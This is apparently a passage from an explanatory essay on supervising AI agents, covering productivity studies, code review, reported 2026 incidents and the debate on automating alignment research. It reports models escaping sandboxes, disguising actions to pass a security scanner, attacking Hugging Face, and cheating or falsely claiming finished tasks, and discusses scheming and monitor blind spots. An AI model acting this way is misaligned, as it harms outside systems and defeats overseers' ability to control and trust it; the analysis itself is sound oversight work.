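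Approving only the irreversible actions takes far less of people's time because there are so few of them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's model Claude to classify nearly a million actions by agents that other businesses had built on it. Only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a person would approve eight actions in a thousand, which would take four minutes. But if the person took 20 minutes to notice each request, the agent would sit idle for a total of two hours and 40 minutes.

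About 80 percent of the actions came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, and 73 percent seemed to have a person involved in some way. Both figures are rough, because Claude had only the context of each action and sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. It also couldn't distinguish real actions from tests.

The 0.8 percent could also be misleading because it treats each action separately, and a series of harmless-looking steps can add up to something nobody would have approved. Even a single reversible action can have consequences: if an agent enters the wrong price on a website, the shop may still have to honour the orders that customers place before anyone corrects it.

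An organisation can often avoid requiring approval for an action by making it reversible. If the insurer's database keeps deleted records for 30 days, the agent can delete duplicates without asking. If its email system holds outgoing messages for ten minutes, staff have some time to stop a bad one. This tends to be cheaper than paying a person to watch the agent, but it doesn't help once an agent has sent confidential data to the wrong place.

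### Do agents make software teams faster?

Programmers were the first to use agents widely, so most of the evidence about productivity comes from software. Early results were discouraging. In the first half of 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed 246 tasks from their own projects. METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The developers expected AI to speed them up, but tasks took 19 percent longer with it (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent).

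That result describes early-2025 tools, and newer ones probably do better. METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. Those ten took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and the new recruits took 4 percent less. Both estimates are also consistent with AI having no effect.

METR considers even these estimates unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they held back tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One participant didn't finish any of the tasks that had to be done without it. The trial therefore probably missed the tasks where AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably also discouraged some developers from taking part.

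An employer could run into the same problem. To find out whether an agent improves performance, it needs a record of how staff do without one. That record is hard to collect once nobody wants to work without the agent, and much easier to collect before introducing it.

The best evidence from inside a company comes from a mid-sized software firm. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. The firm measured output by the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of proposed code changes, which become part of the product when merged. The firm did not limit spending on AI tools.

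*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026, so the company roughly met its target.

AI may not have caused all of this increase. To isolate its effect, the researchers compared each developer's change in output after starting to use AI with that of colleagues whose AI use stayed the same that month. Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer started using AI and kept growing with use, reaching an estimated 46 percent above the starting point by April 2026.

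The direction of the effect is much clearer than its size. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, and more productive people may use it more. He and colleagues also estimated a single average effect using two methods that compare developers only with others who hadn't yet started. These gave 14 and 18 percent, neither significant at the 5 percent level. They think these methods underestimate an effect that grows over time, which is reasonable, but the 46 percent figure is still too uncertain for a company to rely on in its budget.

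The typical pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, so it is unlikely that developers were mostly gaming the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. However, longer code isn't necessarily more useful, and the study didn't measure what the added code was worth.

Starting to use AI raised output by about 44 percent in parts of the codebase created since 2022, but by only 12 percent in older parts, where the effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. A bank that runs on decades-old software may therefore gain much less than this company did.

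### When review becomes the bottleneck

By the end of the study, the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the average reviewer's load roughly doubled.

The company responded mainly by reviewing less of the code by hand. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The share of pull requests on which human reviewers left a written comment also fell, from 39 to 21 percent.

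These percentages understate the change, because the number of pull requests was growing too. For every 100 pull requests before, the company now had 310. The number with a human comment rose from 39 to about 65, so people were reviewing more than before. But the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

A reviewer may read a change carefully and approve it without comment because it needs none. But a busy reviewer can also click "approve" to save the effort of reading it while the company bears the risk, much like the worker who delegates without checking.

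It isn't clear whether the lighter review did any harm. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes stayed about the same, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. Both results are reassuring, but they don't account for undiscovered faults or code that will be hard to maintain.

He and colleagues deliberately count the shift to automated review as part of the effect of adopting AI. The 46 percent is therefore the gain for a company that relied on AI both to write code and to check much of it. A company that insisted on careful human review of every change would probably gain less. AI-written pull requests that people reviewed took about 20 percent longer than others to go from first review to merging.

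*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found the same kind of bottleneck across the industry in a much larger study, which used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

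| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

Developers wrote 17 times as much code but released only 30 percent more software. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human work. They estimate that the two are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. (At 0, extra code would be useless without extra human work, and at higher values one can more easily replace the other.) If code and human work have equal weight, a single stage produces

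(½ × A^−3 + ½ × H^−3)^(−1/3)

where A is the amount of code and H the amount of human work, both starting at 1. The equal weights are only for illustration. If A doubles, output rises by 21 percent. If A rises tenfold, output rises by 26 percent, and no further increase in code can add noticeably more. At that point, 20 percent more human work raises output by almost 20 percent. A company in this position should spend its money on reviewers, or on deciding which changes can safely do without them, before it buys a faster agent.

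Distrust of AI explains only part of the gap between code and releases. Even if the code were perfect, people would still have to decide what to build, fit the pieces together and launch the product. A release can also contain more improvements than it used to, so counting releases may understate the gain. The study mostly covers public code, so it provides little evidence about software that companies write for their own use.

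Users don't seem to have benefited much so far. Demirer and colleagues looked at four large app marketplaces and found more new apps, though the increase varied. They found no rise in how much people used new apps in the apps' first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet.

Surveys of other industries show a similar gap between individual and company-wide gains. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people by the consulting firm McKinsey in May and June 2026. Among respondents at companies with revenue above 1 billion dollars, 40 percent said their company was scaling up its use of agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The figure for smaller companies stayed at 22 percent.

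Eighty percent of respondents who used AI at work said it had made them more productive, but only 37 percent of all respondents said it had added anything to their company's operating profit, about the same as the year before. About 6 percent credited AI with at least 5 percent of that profit and called its impact significant. So few companies may have seen a large gain because of bottlenecks, the cost of the tools, or people overestimating how much AI helps them, as the developers in METR's first trial did. The survey data can't distinguish between these explanations.

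### How people loosen control with experience

Individual users also decide how closely to supervise an agent, and they tend to supervise it less as they get used to it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, normally asks the user to approve each action, but the user can turn on automatic approval. In Anthropic's study, people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40 percent.

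More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for users with around ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

That is plausible, but other explanations fit too. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which go wrong more often. People who had a bad experience may have stopped using the product, leaving the more trusting users. And a rise in interruptions doesn't show that users catch more of the errors. Users most often interrupted to supply missing information or a correction, which accounted for 32 percent of interruptions. Another 17 percent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

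The agent can also stop itself to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Like a confidence threshold, this helps only if the agent's confidence is low when it is likely to be wrong.

Anthropic argues that agents could handle more autonomy than people give them. The longest 0.1 percent of agent turns lasted about 45 minutes in January 2026, while METR had estimated that one of Anthropic's models could do tasks that take people nearly five hours, with a 50 percent success rate. Few managers would leave an agent alone with work that it fails half the time. As Anthropic points out, METR's figure is also the time a person would need, not how long the agent runs. The company sells these agents, so it has a commercial interest in people using them more freely.

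Anthropic's advice on regulation is easier to accept. It says governments shouldn't require a person to approve every action an agent takes, because this would slow people down without necessarily making anyone safer. It matters more that someone can see what the agent is doing and stop it in time. Programmers can do this unusually well because they can run the code to see if it works. A doctor supervising an agent may have no such test and might need to redo the whole diagnosis to check it.

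Developers increasingly rely on AI, but many probably use it without trusting it, because they can test its work or because their employer expects them to use it. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of developers, 46 percent said they didn't trust AI output. In its 2026 survey, which He and colleagues cite, over 70 percent said they used AI every day. The surveys were a year apart, so some of the doubters may have changed their minds.

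### When AI companies pause their own models

AI companies use their own newest models before anyone else does, and in 2026 several of those models did things their developers had tried to prevent. The companies then had to decide how much work to stop and what would convince them to resume it.

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a model designed to work alone for very long periods had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a well-known geometry problem posed by Paul Erdős. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a test from when staff began using it. The model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a better method. It had instructions to share the results only on the company's internal chat, but it followed the contest's rules, which said to post them on GitHub. It spent an hour finding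 a flaw in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to keep it off the internet, and then published its method.

Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them. The persistence that made the new model good at mathematics also made it better at getting around restrictions, so OpenAI couldn't easily have one without the other. In another test, the model disguised its actions to get past a security scanner and told the user it was doing so. Each step could pass a system that checked actions one at a time.

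OpenAI stopped all internal use of the model. Before restoring it, the company built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows each task from start to finish and can pause it. It then reran some of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. One miss was a command to shut down every process the model was allowed to stop on its machine, which did no harm only because it timed out.

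Staff then got limited access back. OpenAI didn't say how long the pause had lasted, but reported on 20 July that it had seen no serious evasion in the several weeks since. Its retest used the same kinds of failure that the company had just designed the safeguards to catch, so the retest couldn't show how well they would work against new kinds.

OpenAI had a much more serious failure in the same month. From 11 to 13 July, its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. METR's independent investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks.) The company also kept its largest planned training run on hold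 until 28 August.

Another incident followed on 20 September, when an OpenAI agent in training got past a filter and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It gave no end date and said it would resume training only when confident it had additional safeguards. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) says the company also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its limits in internal tests.

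The attack on Hugging Face led Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, it disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems in three incidents during tests run by an outside company. The models were supposed to have no internet access, but someone had set up the test environment wrongly. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Rep. Casar complained that the earliest incident had gone unnoticed for about three months, and that Anthropic began its review only two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The records had existed all along, but logging achieves little unless someone reviews the logs.

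According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests. Before the tests resumed, it added software that blocks models' attempts to escape and alerts a person. Outside testers had to agree to check that their sandboxes were sealed, state the limits of each exercise in the instructions and monitor the models as they worked.

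For several weeks, Anthropic also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks. Most training had resumed by 31 August, once similar monitoring was in place. Some of the riskiest environments were still off, pending human review or an improved monitor.

Anthropic had already tried a broader pause that April, when it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month. It had been building them faster than its staff could check them, and faulty environments can teach a model to cheat, for example by rewarding it for fooling the grader. The company found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments in use, and required every repaired one to pass a new review before it could be used again.

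Some evidence suggests that the April freeze was worthwhile. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where cheating was possible. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems, while the company's ordinary models didn't behave nearly as badly. This shows that faulty training can cause serious misbehaviour, but not how much the freeze prevented.

Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work that spring, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work. Setting the criteria in advance makes it harder for impatient managers to declare a problem solved.

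Even so, the effort missed the tests run by outside companies, where the July incidents happened. Similarly, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a hacking test while OpenAI was reporting good results from its new safeguards on internal use. An organisation that tightens control over an agent after a failure should therefore list everywhere else the agent runs, including at its contractors. Anthropic later acknowledged that its checks before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe, so it couldn't have relied on them to decide where to look.

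Neither company has published what it lost by pausing, so it is hard to judge whether they paused too much or too little. Each also set its own conditions for resuming and decided when it had met them. Competition gives them a reason to be lenient, since a company that pauses alone may fall behind its rivals. Anthropic has called for a lawful and verifiable way for the whole industry to slow down together, which would mean each company lost less by pausing. A hospital that switches off an agent is under much less pressure to turn it back on, provided it has kept enough staff who can do the work.

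## Should AI be relied on to manage the problems that AI creates?

An AI company that stops using AI to watch its own agents may have no other way to watch them, whereas a hospital that switches off a diagnostic AI still has its doctors. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* (2026) reports that about 30,000 AI agents do research and engineering inside Anthropic at any one time, and that the company spends 6 to 12 percent of its computing resources on safety monitoring. If one person could follow ten agents, watching them all would take 3,000 people on every shift. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές προειδοποιούν ότι η πρόοδος στην AI μπορεί να ξεπεράσει την ανθρώπινη* (2026), a Greek news report, reports that the outside investigators of the attack on Hugging Face said they needed AI to analyse it.

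Suppose agents make 1,000 changes to a company's software each day, and 20 of the changes contain a serious fault. Staff have time to read only 100 of the changes. They spot 80 percent of the faults in those, so they catch an average of 1.6 faults a day. An AI monitor spots only half of the faults in what it reads, but it reads all 1,000 changes, so it catches ten. A company that rejected the monitor as unreliable would let through about eight more faults a day.

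But the monitor may be a similar system to the agents. If neither can recognise the ten faults the monitor misses, faults of that kind will get through every day, and the monitor's clean reports will make the software look safer than it is.

### The argument for using AI

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety* (2025), argues that refusing AI's help with AI safety would be foolish. He describes two feedback loops. In one, better AI speeds up the research that makes AI more capable. In the other, AI that is safe enough to use helps people handle the next systems safely, for example by monitoring agents, testing new models for dangerous behaviour or securing computers against attack. If AI labour drives only the first loop, safety work will depend on people who are too few and too slow to keep up.

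The first loop may already be speeding up. In *AI #193* (November 2026), Zvi quotes a filing in which Anthropic tells investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Carlsmith thinks slowing AI development would help, but he doubts the world will manage a pause long enough for people to do all the safety work themselves.

His next essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), applies the argument to alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems behave as intended. He thinks researchers should first aim to build an AI that can safely do this research at least as well as the best human experts. People who could build a safe AI far more capable than themselves could also build this one, so aiming for it first doesn't rule out building the more capable AI later. The automated researcher would speed up the rest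 of the work and might succeed where people alone would fail.

The best time to do this would be what Carlsmith calls the sweet spot, when AI systems are capable enough to help a great deal but can't overpower humanity, given the precautions in place. He admits that this period might be very short or never come.

### The circularity objection

Critics reply that people have to align AI before they can safely use it to work on alignment. Leahy and co-authors, whom Carlsmith quotes, call the plan an ordering error for this reason.

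Carlsmith answers that people don't need to do much physics before they can build an AI that does physics. Much alignment research is ordinary experimental science: researchers train a model, test whether it deceives people, change the training and test again. People have a good record of judging this sort of work. He is more worried about conceptual research, such as deciding whether an overall safety argument holds, because no experiment settles such questions in time. He plans to automate the experimental work first and use much of it to develop better ways of checking conceptual research.

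Some of these methods could be tested on questions with known answers. For example, researchers could take recent results in string theory that an AI has never seen, and ask physicists from other fields to reproduce them by using one of the methods with the AI. If the physicists succeed, the method lets people get good work from an AI in a field they can't judge well on their own.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that the plan to automate alignment research could fail even if the AI isn't trying to mislead anyone. Training on human feedback rewards research that looks right to human judges, so the remaining mistakes tend to be ones people don't notice. The AI may also make mistakes that no person would make, which reviewers wouldn't think to look for.

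Combining the results of many studies is also risky, because the studies may share the same mistake. Suppose ten studies conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 20 percent chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, all ten will be wrong about once in ten million times. If they all rest on a single assumption that has a 20 percent chance of being false, all ten will be wrong one time in five. Studies by copies of the same AI are especially likely to share assumptions, and those assumptions may be hard to spot. In most sciences, later experiments would expose the mistake, but here a company might discover it only after releasing a dangerous system.

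Bowkis and colleagues also doubt that an AI's success on questions with known answers is good enough evidence that it can answer harder ones. The skill would have to carry over, and nobody can measure whether it does without being able to judge the harder answers. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* at LessWrong adds that companies can ultimately judge progress in AI capabilities by revenue, while alignment research has no such measure. Companies can also try again after a capabilities failure, the commenter says, but an alignment failure might be permanent.

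Carlsmith accepts much of this. The main disagreement is over how much conceptual work people must finish before AI can safely help with it. He is cautiously optimistic that they won't need to make major conceptual advances first, but he doesn't claim to know.

An AI system may also secretly pursue its own goals while appearing to cooperate, which researchers call scheming. A schemer might do excellent work in medicine but sabotage its work on AI safety or withhold its best efforts, so its record in medicine would be weak evidence that its safety research could be trusted. Carlsmith replies that scheming may not arise, or that developers may learn to detect and prevent it. Otherwise, they would have to check a schemer's output very thoroughly to get useful safety research from it, which he calls quite scary.

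Less elaborate dishonesty is already common. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 percent of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks 29 percent of the time. The tests were designed to elicit this behavior, so the rates in ordinary work are probably lower. But safety researchers will sometimes give an AI a problem that has no solution, and they need it to report that it failed.

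### Fixing faults that have a score

Agents have done well at safety research when they could measure their progress. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten known faults in much smaller models. The faults included deception, agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests.

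Five agents worked on each fault in parallel. Each one read earlier research, proposed a training method, and used it to train the small model for about half an hour. A separate program scored the result on several benchmarks, and the agent tried again, for up to 48 hours. The agents could also see one another's results. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

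(result after training − result before) / (perfect result − result before)

If a model was honest in 60 percent of test cases before training and 80 percent after, the method closed half of the gap to 100 percent. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these scores across benchmarks, so a method that closed half of the gap on two benchmarks but none of it on a third scored zero. An ordinary average would have given it 33 percent. This made it harder to succeed by exploiting the quirks of one benchmark. The researchers also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

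The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on benchmarks the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety research each had up to eight hours to develop a method. They covered seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human method on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the people closed 20 percent.

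Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was unequal. The people never saw how their methods scored, so they couldn't improve them. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, and the best of many noisy scores tends to be too high. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied at random with a standard deviation of 3 points, the top score would be about 8 points too high on average. The unseen benchmarks show that the methods helped, but not that the agents would beat people who could also see their scores and try again.

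The agents didn't seem to need human ideas, though, since starting them from one of the people's proposals made no clear difference to their results. Wen, Qiu and colleagues had already reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that agents outperformed human researchers on another problem with a measurable goal, which was to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

Chen and colleagues found cheating by agents in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4 percent, and excluded those cases. Most of these agents had resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance, while a few had disguised a plan that broke the rules. But Claude Opus 4.8 both powered the agents and confirmed each case, so the 2.4 percent would miss any kind of cheating that the model fails to recognise.

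In a further test, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. This is close to what Carlsmith's plan requires. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65 percent on a simulated audit for the ten faults, compared with 72 percent for the model Anthropic released after full alignment training. But Sonnet 5 had been working to raise the score on that same audit, so the result probably overstates how well the model would behave elsewhere.

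### Research that needs judgement

The same model did much worse at research with no score to aim for. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting changes in the data reaching a certain kind of model. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of AI use and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' work as if reviewing it for the conference.

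The agents did all of the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction had expected them to get stuck on errors. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents began with sensible ideas, then abandoned them after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. One had set aside 42 hours to explore different approaches but settled on one after five hours. The other tried a few ways of detecting changes in the data, and when they failed, it argued that no such detector could exist. Both agents spent less than half of their budget for AI use. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second task with GPT-5.6 Sol, it made many of the same mistakes, although it spent its whole budget in just over two days.

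AI reviewers identified many of the faults that the authors later found, and the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft. But the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed to start again with a better experiment. Chen's agents could try another method every half hour or so and keep whatever raised the score, but a rejected paper doesn't come with a number that shows which new experiment would help.

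This may mean that AI is better at criticising research than at doing it, but two papers aren't enough to show that. Both were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good.

The study has other limits. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and some of the lead researchers disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. No person attempted the same questions in six days, and the original authors had spent much longer on them. Newer models may do better. Still, the graders objected mainly to the choice of data and the reasoning, which more time might not have fixed.

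Safety research needs judgment as well as work that can be scored against a benchmark. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) distinguishes running experiments, working out what to aim for and how to measure it, and making a particular system more aligned. Cotton-Barratt argues that these differ in what it takes to automate them and in how much damage a subtly misaligned AI could do in each. An agent can raise a model's score on a deception benchmark, but someone has to judge whether the higher score means the model is more honest. Chen and colleagues warn that agents have no target when a fault is too new or rare to have a benchmark. A company that relied on automated research might therefore fix the dangers it already understood and wrongly conclude that its systems were safe.

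### Checking benefit claims with an algorithm

Public authorities have long had more to inspect than their staff can manage, though people rather than AI produce most of it. In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions has used an algorithm to choose which housing benefit claims officials should review. In a pilot, 64 percent of the claims it marked as high risk were wrong, but after the national rollout only about a third were. The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) reports that over three years, officials spent about £4.4 million reviewing more than 200,000 correct claims.

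Those figures imply that the reviews also found about 100,000 incorrect claims, and that each review cost about 22 pounds. Since officials did three reviews for every incorrect claim they found, each incorrect claim cost about 66 pounds to find. That could easily be worthwhile for the department, but this calculation leaves out the worry and paperwork for people who had done nothing wrong.

The figures also don't show how much the algorithm helped. To find out, the department would have to review a random sample of claims and count how many were incorrect. The sample would also show how many incorrect claims the algorithm missed.

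A mistaken flag did limited harm as long as an official looked at the claim before changing anyone's benefits. But from October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let a system called MiDAS accuse people of fraud and penalise them with no official involved. Robert Charette's *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (2018) reports that when the state reviewed these cases, it found that the software had been wrong in 85 percent of the 40,195 cases it decided alone. The agency had been wrong in 44 percent of the 22,589 cases in which a person had some part.

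MiDAS followed fixed rules and was much cruder than current AI. The two groups of cases may also have differed, so we can't tell from the review how much the officials helped. But they clearly didn't make the system safe, and many people had already lost wages or tax refunds by the time the state admitted its mistakes.

### When is this kind of reliance defensible?

Relying on AI is easiest to defend when its output takes less work to check than to produce. If an AI reports a security flaw and supplies a program that exploits it, an engineer can run the program in an isolated copy of the system and see whether it works, so it hardly matters whether the engineer trusts the AI. But if the AI reports that it searched the whole system and found no flaws, the engineer would have to repeat the search to be sure. AI is therefore safer to rely on for finding evidence of danger than for certifying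 that there is none.

When an AI reviews work and reports no problems, planting faults in the work can partly test whether that report is reliable, just as it can with human reviewers. The test is weaker if the AI may be scheming, since it could recognise the planted faults and report only those.

A second AI monitor adds little if it misses the same faults as the first. A model from another developer may be more independent than a copy of the first, but developers often use similar training data, so a company should measure how often both monitors miss the same faults.

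People can provide some of this independence even when they can't read everything. Suppose the monitor in the earlier example flags 30 changes a day, of which 10 contain real faults. Staff check those 30 and use their other 70 readings on a random sample of the changes it passed. They would find a missed fault about every two days, so within a week or two they would probably know that the monitor had a blind spot, which they might never discover if they read only the flagged changes.

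Relying on AI is also easier to defend if people can undo the effects. If a monitor wrongly pauses an agent, the company loses some of the agent's work but can restart it after someone reviews the pause. If an AI wrongly approves a dangerous model for release, the company may not be able to recall the model.

Finally, people have to decide what counts as success. Bowkis and colleagues warn that if agents design the measures of safety they are trying to improve, a flaw in one measure could spread through all the research that uses it. Even a measure that people chose can have unintended effects. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2023), Hadi Elzayn and colleagues estimated that the US tax authority audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others, although it didn't know taxpayers' race. In simulations, Black taxpayers tended to be audited at higher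 rates when audits were chosen to avoid finding nothing, but not when they were chosen to find the most unpaid tax. Both goals sound reasonable, and an algorithm can't determine which one a tax authority should have.

Where these conditions don't hold, an institution can reduce the amount of AI work until its staff can inspect it, as Anthropic did when it froze changes to its training environments. This reduces output, so it makes the most sense where a missed fault would do irreversible harm.
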